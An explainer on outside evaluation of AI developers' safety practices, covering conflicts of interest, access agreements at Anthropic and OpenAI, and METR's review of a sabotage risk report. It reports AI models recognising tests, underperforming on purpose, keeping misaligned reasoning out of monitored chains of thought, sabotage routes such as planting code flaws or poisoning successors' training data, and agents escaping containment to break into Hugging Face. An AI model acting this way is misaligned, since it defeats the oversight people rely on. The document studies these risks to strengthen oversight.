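# Third-party evaluation of AI developers' safety practices, and the conflict of interest when the developer pays

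## What third-party evaluation of safety practices is

In a third-party evaluation of safety practices, outsiders examine how an AI developer finds and limits the risks of its own models. Developers here are companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their safety practices include testing models before release, monitoring models in use, maintaining security, handling incidents, and deciding what to train and when to release it. The evaluators read internal documents, question staff and run their own tests. Since autumn 2026, a few have also worked inside the companies for weeks or months, which is called embedded evaluation.

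Most of what an evaluator learns in this way comes from the company it evaluates. That company usually also picks the evaluator, and sometimes pays it. These arrangements raise concerns about conflicts of interest, meaning ties or incentives that could lead an evaluator to report something other than what it found.

### Testing a model and examining a company

Testing a model is the simpler job. The evaluator gives the model tasks and records what it does, such as whether it can break into a computer system or whether it behaves differently when it seems to notice a test. This requires only a way to run the model, so an evaluator doesn't need permission if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that has done much of the best-known work in this field, lists its risk assessments on its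 website. It marks three tests from the first half of 2025 "No company involvement", all of them on models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download. It marks the rest of the list "Partnership".

Examining a company's practices nearly always requires working with the company, because the evidence is inside it. An evaluator may need to find out whether the monitoring catches an AI agent that misbehaves on the developer's own servers, and whether anyone reads the alerts. Other questions are who approved a release, whether anyone objected, and whether the company kept to its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. A model's answers to test questions reveal none of this. In a METR project from March 2026, researchers red-teamed Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, attacking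 them to look for weaknesses. The company relies on these systems as a safeguard, and a member of the public could not have tested them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that people can be misled when they judge a whole company by testing one component, such as a model, in isolation. They call this an abstraction error. They say risk comes from how software, hardware and governance interact, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. When they surveyed the field in December 2025, they found that outside assessments mostly covered what models can do and tend to do, and that few examined companies' risk governance or safety culture.

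The paper also has a set of definitions, and they're worth having exactly:

- Verification is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The authors' example of a property is a figure for the computing power used in training.
- Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them.
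- An assessment is any activity that involves verification, evaluation or both.
- An audit is one kind of assessment: a systematic process, based on evidence, in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to provide assurance that what the organisation has stated is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

Assurance is the degree of confidence a reader may place in the conclusion, given the evidence behind it.

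Verification and evaluation need separate names because an evaluator who only verifies could truthfully confirm every sentence in a bad safety argument. Suppose a developer writes that ten biologists spent three weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model and failed. An evaluator can verify this by looking at the logs and talking to the biologists. Judging whether ten people and three weeks are enough to find the danger is evaluation, and the answer might well be no.

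Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI audit" for work that includes both activities and is based on deep, secure access to non-public information. They write that such auditing does not yet exist, but they also count a 2025 METR review among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels. These statements are a bit hard to reconcile, and the meaning of "audit" is unsettled enough that "evaluator" is the safer term for the people doing the work.

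### Who the evaluators are

One nonprofit evaluator, METR, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). It says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to models and let it use them for free.

Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to lead evaluation work inside Anthropic. The work includes red-teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing alignment, roughly whether a model pursues what its developer intended.

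Governments have evaluators too, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release by arrangement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't do all the evaluation themselves, because most struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's pace, and because it is unwise to concentrate oversight of AI in any single institution. They propose that private bodies do the examining while governments set minimum requirements for competence and independence and punish negligent or misleading work, much as in financial auditing.

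The last group grades companies from the outside. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives developers letter grades based on public documents and a questionnaire. These graders don't need anyone's permission to publish, but they see less of a company's practices than the other groups do.

### Why anyone wants outsiders

A developer knows far more about its models than the public does, and Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important. Some dangerous systems may never be released. Developers withhold some details because attackers could use them. Systems in which several models interact are harder to understand from their final output. A capable model may also deceive its testers or underperform on purpose.

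The developer also gains from a favourable account. It has to judge whether its product is too risky to release while competing to release it, and the same paper describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a deadline. This can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith, because people in a close-knit team tend to censor their own doubts and explain away warnings. Outsiders are less likely to do this.

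Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about their safety practices, even though doing so would let anyone check them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It proposes instead that evaluators see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else.

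The evaluator stands in for the public, but only as far as it can examine what it needs to and report what it finds. The confidentiality that makes an evaluator necessary also gives the developer a respectable reason to withhold information from the evaluator or ask for redactions before a report is published. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what matters for judging a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

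There is some evidence that outside evaluators help. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But government-backed testers ran these tests, mostly on models and their safeguards, so it's less clear how much this evidence applies to a small nonprofit examining how a company makes decisions. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI developers and would have more work if the paper's proposals were widely adopted.

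### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

The first entry on METR's list, dated March 2023, is its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR was then a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Some people thought it had audited the two models, and it later corrected them in a statement. METR described the work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations, and said it had not provided meaningful oversight.

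METR gave three reasons. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to share its findings outside the companies. No one had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI, the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. METR wrote that it wanted third-party evaluators to have formal arrangements and commitments on access, and that it did not yet have them.

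For the next two and a half years METR mostly tested models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That changed in October 2025, when within one week METR published a summary of its review of OpenAI's methods for assessing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, and a review of a pilot "sabotage risk report" from Anthropic. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose, so METR was judging the company's reasoning as well as its model. METR published reviews of two more Anthropic reports in March and May 2026.

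In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. OpenAI then let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down the development of AI, the other being AI's growing ability to build its own successors. In the essay, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". In practice, their access to internal tools, records and colleagues would be close to that of the developer's own risk staff. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both how it trains its models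 and the finished products. A later passage, which appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, describes them checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commitment a great idea the same day and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported, and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence" a few days later.

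Amodei's precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is limited because a bank supervisor works for a regulator and the bank can't remove them, while a developer can end the access it gave an evaluator under a voluntary pledge.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page and is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. Each signatory agreed to four layers of checks:

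1. The company runs internal controls on its models, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories settled almost nothing about how outside evaluators should do their work. They named no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, but agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. CNBC listed funding, access and lines of reporting among the open questions. The evaluator's task is also modest. In the wording that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the evaluator assesses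 whether the controls "are operating as intended", presumably by the company. Read narrowly, this requires only verification, so a company with weak controls would meet its commitment if an evaluator found that they operated as the company intended.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented them as fulfilling the accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found that claim plausible but thought the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised in September. Also in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law.

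### What the developer holds over its evaluator

Until some such law exists, a developer may hold four levers over the people who examine it: choice, money, access and publication.

A developer's influence over a review begins with choosing the evaluator, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's November agreements, the company in many cases approves each member of the evaluator's team and can select the employees they talk to. A developer with this power doesn't have to pressure evaluators, because it can pick one whose methods or temperament it already likes.

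Money is the most familiar of the four. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the fee is only part of the problem. An evaluator also has to consider whether an unfavourable report will lose it future business.

Dependence on a developer for access creates a conflict of interest even when the developer pays nothing. An evaluator that relies on the developer's continued goodwill for models, data and entry to the building could lose them, and this access dependence applies to METR as much as to a paid firm. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

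A developer can have a say over what the public reads about an evaluation. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the developer's consent. How much this restricts the evaluator depends on what the developer counts as confidential.

Few evaluators depend fully on the developer for all four of selection, payment, access and permission to publish. METR depended on DeepSeek for none of these when it tested DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR takes no fee for its work inside Anthropic and may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic did, however, choose METR and grant it access. Faculty is in a weaker position. Anthropic chose it, pays for its work and grants its access. Anthropic also told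 Reuters in October that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluator firms, which would seem to include Faculty.

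## Agreeing scope and access

A developer and an evaluator fix most of these conditions in an agreement before the work starts. They have to settle what question the evaluator will answer, which models and period the answer will cover, and which systems, records and people the evaluator may consult. They also have to settle who may join the evaluation team, what security rules it must follow, and who resolves disputes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's announcement of its November agreements, has headings for scoping, on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

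Readers of the final report need to know these terms too, because it's easy to mistake a good result on a narrow question for evidence of overall safety. *Audit Cards* (2025), which builds on a survey of 28 earlier works on evaluating AI, proposes that reports give six kinds of context: the auditor's identity, the scope, the method, the auditor's access to resources, the integrity of the process and the mechanisms for review. The agreement affects nearly all of these, and an evaluator who signs weak terms can't fully compensate by working harder later.

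### Three questions, from narrow to broad

The narrowest question is whether something the developer claims is true. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems work covertly against the people in charge of them, has organised its pilot at OpenAI this way. The subject of Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to get around the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. thezvi quotes OpenAI's list of the four claims that Apollo will assess. In substance they are:

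1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Framing the question this way makes it fairly clear what evidence the evaluator needs. To check the first claim, Apollo needs the training data and a record of which behaviour was rewarded. To check the third, it needs to know what the models did on the company's own systems and what the monitors flagged. OpenAI has similarly argued that the most useful reports on outside testing specify which claim the test setup addresses.

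If the developer chooses the claims, it could offer several true ones and leave out the one that matters. This is less of a worry with Apollo Research. On 1 October it published its own list of four claims that "every safety case must make" (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough), and the four claims at OpenAI seem to come from that list.

An outside reviewer can also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, call this a third-party compliance review. Suppose a framework promises that the company will test each new model for help with biological weapons before staff start using it, and that a senior executive will sign off the results. The reviewer checks whether the test was done, whether it came before staff got the model, and whether the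 executive signed. This takes less scientific judgement than deciding whether a model is scheming, but the reviewer needs to see records of decisions, including any that embarrass the company. Homewood and colleagues think such reviews can make companies keep to their frameworks more closely and give people inside and outside the company more assurance. The drawbacks they list are security risks, expense and possible damage to the company's reputation.

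A compliance review can't be stricter than the framework it uses. If a company promises only "appropriate" safeguards, nearly any safeguards will pass. A company can also make compliance easier by weakening its framework.

The blogger thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. The closest is a planned follow-up by the nonprofit Transluce, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, during which OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how evaluation results inform its decisions to release models. Anthropic has gone further, at least on paper. Its September plans included such checks, and its October terms let METR publish findings on the company's practices as well as on risks and incidents. Neither the plans nor the terms commit METR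 to reviewing Anthropic's framework line by line.

An evaluator can also ask how much risk the developer's models pose overall. Most people would probably want this answered before the other two questions, and the developer can't steer the answer by picking the claims. METR's October proposal for an "alignment assessment" comes close to asking this question. Mother Jones describes it as an attempt at a comprehensive method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents.

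It's also the hardest of the three to answer. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system to many interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result, and called the situation "a mess". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test's specific settings. So an overall verdict will usually carry less assurance than a verdict on a single claim, even when the evaluator has excellent access.

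OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. In the first phase, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for doing well at tasks). METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change them as it learns more. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR won't learn much from it about a problem that arose in a different run, or about an older model that OpenAI's staff use every day.

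### Time, and the period under review

The time evaluators are given has varied a great deal. Mother Jones reported that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days on site at OpenAI, and six in total after being invited back twice. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A METR study of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, described in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, drew on about 11 weeks of work with internal data, from mid-August to late October, and on interviews with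 employees. That study was separate from the embedded evaluation that Anthropic announced in October.

The agreement also has to specify which part of the company's history the evaluator may examine. At OpenAI, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article. This limit matters most for the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo finds no attempts, that result will support the claim only for the models and periods it examined.

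### From test access to a desk in the office

Until recently, "access" mostly meant access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its answers, much as a customer would. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the numbers inside the model as it runs. Grey-box access falls between them and may include the raw chain of thought, the working notes a reasoning model writes before it answers.

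METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful baseline because it came a few months before embedding began. METR (2026) had remote API access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with its safeguards off. OpenAI also provided the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up tests and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication.

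This was more than early testers got, but it was still only access to a nearly finished product and some written answers. Apollo has argued that this kind of access is becoming less informative for two reasons.

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests have been valuable for a first look at safety, but that a model that can tell a test from real use can adapt its behaviour. This particularly affects tests for deception, where the evaluator wants to know what the model does when it thinks it is not being watched.

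The other reason is timing. In late September Apollo Research argued that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has proposed a "training-run assessment" to deal with this. Apollo Research lists what an evaluator could examine in one:

- checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from partway through training
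- rollouts, the records of the model's attempts at training tasks
- the environments in which the model practised and the signals that rewarded it
- the example data that developers used to fine-tune it
- how the developer responded to warning signs along the way

Suppose a model cheats on its tasks early in training and later appears to stop. It may have learned either not to cheat or not to get caught, and the finished model could show no signs of cheating in either case. An evaluator with access to checkpoints and rollouts might be able to tell which happened by looking at what the model was doing, and what was earning it rewards, in the weeks when the cheating disappeared. Apollo says it intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers adopting them. The argument still seems sound, because a finished model contains no log of its training, so only the developer's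 records can show how its behavior developed.

Employee-like access also includes the company's internal systems and people. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself does.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio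 more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

OpenAI has no tiers and negotiated separate terms with each of its four evaluators. The table shows both companies' arrangements, with a dash where there is no detail.

| Agreement | Team size | Length | Scope | Exclusions | Who approves evaluators | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | – | – | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Matters outside the narrow investigation | Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's approval |
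| Anthropic, second tier | – | – | More information than in the first tier | – | Anthropic | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | 6 | Pledged as ongoing | Risks, incidents and company practices | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anthropic | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
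| OpenAI and Apollo Research | 6 | 4 months | Four claims about subversion | Other claims, models and periods; material OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI and METR | – | – | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Other training runs, in the first phase | OpenAI | – |
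| OpenAI and Transluce | – | 6 weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Models and evaluations that OpenAI has not approved | OpenAI, person by person | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | – | – | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | – | OpenAI | Publishes findings as the work progresses |

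METR's two rows show very different levels of access. At Anthropic, METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the risk assessment teams. At OpenAI, they have access to one training run and a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring system again, with the scope still to be settled.

Even METR's access at Anthropic is limited. METR probably can't see information that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can't see, and it may be important to know that those teams lack it. The excluded categories could also matter. A model's architecture can affect whether it reasons in text that a monitor can read. Legal privilege protects confidential dealings with lawyers, so a company may be able to keep the results of an internal investigation from an evaluator by having its lawyers run the investigation.

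Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. From early December, its staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from past training and testing, and safety case documents. They can't publish results about internal-only models, which leaves a gap because some dangerous systems may never be released. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will read them, but the public won't.

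Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, looks a lot like contract work, as thezvi noted. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use its tools to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside check on the company.

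### What the evaluators had asked for

METR published its conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms. Reuters reported that METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments with unreleased models, METR wrote that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones notes that this included training code and the company's simulation tools.

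In its principles, dated 30 September, Apollo calls for assessments built around specific claims, with public reports. The day before, it had argued for "employee-equivalent access". A group of evaluators also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it seems to fail this test.

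The evaluators did best on disclosing the limits of their work. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work.

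Apollo also got many of the records on its list for a training-run assessment. OpenAI will provide relevant code and datasets, results from reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints, UA.News reported. Apollo's access to people is more limited, because OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's team may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates.

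### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics quickly compared the November terms with Altman's September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, is the main critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging tool.

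Formal documents record what a company decided, but an evaluator would learn more from Slack messages about whether anyone objected or whether people took an alert seriously. An evaluator who can't read those messages also has a harder time knowing which documents to request.

thezvi quotes three safety researchers who saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, given what Altman had promised. "Nobody had a good answer", Balesni wrote. The three have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main point.

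OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told Boise State Public Radio that the company would share what it learns to help establish best practices. OpenAI also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

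This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't really answer the criticism. Altman's pledge didn't depend on a standard existing, and Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier without one. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". That is accurate, but it means evaluators have less access than employees. OpenAI could still close the gap, and the planned follow-up with Transluce, which would include access to more models, would be a step in that direction.

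### Why developers want limits

Besides the worry about trade secrets, deep access creates a security problem, because attackers can target each additional person who can reach a company's systems.

Evaluators are small organisations, and attackers target them. METR disclosed two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. In February, METR (2026) described its precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

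The tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity evaluation. Evaluators sometimes run such tests on models with lowered safeguards to measure what the models can do. These incidents give developers a fair argument for keeping the most dangerous tests on their own premises.

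METR's staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's hardware, and OpenAI provides devices and infrastructure for Transluce. This probably makes leaks and accidents less likely. It could also let the developer see what the evaluators are looking at, which might matter if they are investigating something the developer would prefer to leave alone.

These are good reasons for some limits. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't easily check this because it can't see what OpenAI withholds.

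### Who settles a disagreement

Transluce's agreement has the clearest procedure for settling disagreements. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If Transluce objects to a decision on access, redactions or other conditions, it first raises the objection with its contact at OpenAI, and can then appeal to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and the committee is probably a better judge than the managers whose work is being evaluated. But it is part of the foundation's board, so no step in the procedure involves anyone from outside the OpenAI organisations.

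That leaves publicity as the evaluator's main leverage. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can tell readers, so OpenAI has to consider how the refusal will look. This works only if the evaluator has kept the right to speak and is willing to use it. In an earlier pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR offered participating companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without METR announcing it. METR explained that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the process.

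## Reviewing documents and written answers

The simplest way to examine a developer's safety practices is to read what the company has written about them and then ask questions. The evaluator can do this without working in the company's office or having a copy of the model. METR has published at least five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the first in October 2025 and the latest in November 2026.

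METR follows roughly the same procedure each time, though it skips steps in some reviews. It receives the unredacted report, restates the argument, and works out which assumptions the conclusion depends on. It then asks for records, sends written questions, judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and compares the unredacted report with the public version. The clearest account of these steps is in an appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

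### How the first review worked

Anthropic (2025) wrote the pilot report as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The report covers the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

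On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft that included the proposed redactions and their replacement text, so METR could see from the start both what Anthropic had written and what it planned to publish.

METR restated the argument as nine routes to catastrophe and three general claims that make all nine less likely. One route was a model planting hidden flaws in code, and another was a model poisoning the training data of its successors. The three claims were:

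1. Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks.
2. When it takes on complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even if someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Restating an argument this way lets the reviewer grade each part separately. For each claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. METR called an objection "critical" only if the objection was likely to change the report's main conclusion. Anthropic now does more of the splitting into claims itself. The misalignment part of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight numbered claims, two of them with subclaims.

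METR received three kinds of nonpublic evidence: existing documents, written answers to its questions, and spoken answers from employees. The documents included a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds for autonomy. Such documents are probably the best evidence of the three, because the company wrote them for its own purposes before the reviewer asked. A company can more easily tailor a written answer, but the answer leaves a record that someone else can contradict.

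### The checklist of assumptions

Early in the review, METR wrote down what it would need to assume about the models and asked Anthropic to confirm each item, with a short explanation. It had done something similar with OpenAI for GPT-5. A developer that confirms such an item gives an attestation, a formal statement that a fact is true. METR published the questions, which included these:

- Nobody trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its performance on the capabilities that count towards the thresholds.
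- The model has no surprising features that METR hasn't heard about, such as a notepad that many copies of it share.
- Training did not reward the model for a chain of thought that humans approve of, or penalise it for writing about scheming or cheating.
- Nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and monitoring was in place that should have caught it.
- METR's access is good enough to get performance close to the best that Anthropic has seen internally.
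- Anthropic has shared everything it knows that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities could be.

If any of these is false, a good test result may mean very little. For example, a low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could.

METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers or, in general, say which items the company had confirmed. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. By the time it published, it had completed one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in it.

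METR then asked for more detail on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how much more computing power had gone into newer models
- whether training had put pressure on the chain of thought
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it

On the last point, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its framework related to sabotage.

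The question about computing power shows a limit of written answers. Anthropic explained how it had made its estimates, but METR had no direct way to verify them and had to trust Anthropic. Readers have to trust METR in turn, because Anthropic redacted the estimates from the public report. METR thought this redaction was appropriate, but listed it among the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

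### One claim, from assertion to verdict

The fourth of those points led to a correction concerning the second of Anthropic's three claims, that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If the claim is true, a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought has a good chance of detecting a plot.

This works only if training hasn't taught the model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of its chain of thought. A developer that penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat may only teach it not to write this down. METR's checklist covered this, and Anthropic at first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought.

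When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible after all, and revised parts of the risk report. It later published information on the subject in the system card (the technical document released with a model) for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

METR mostly agreed with the claim but had a significant objection to the reasoning behind it. A model might leave thoughts about misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, either naturally or as a result of training, and would then show few signs of them. METR also pointed out that the claim covers only complex tasks. Recognising a test may be simple enough to do without written reasoning, which would make good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and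 partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

Anthropic found the error by checking after METR asked a question; METR had not found it in any record. This is a strength of written questions, since a company may not have checked something until an outsider asks. But Anthropic's first answer about how it had trained its own model was wrong, or at least too confident, and would probably have gone uncorrected without the follow-up. METR pressed on only five points, so it's hard to know how many other answers would have changed under the same pressure.

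### Two versions of one review

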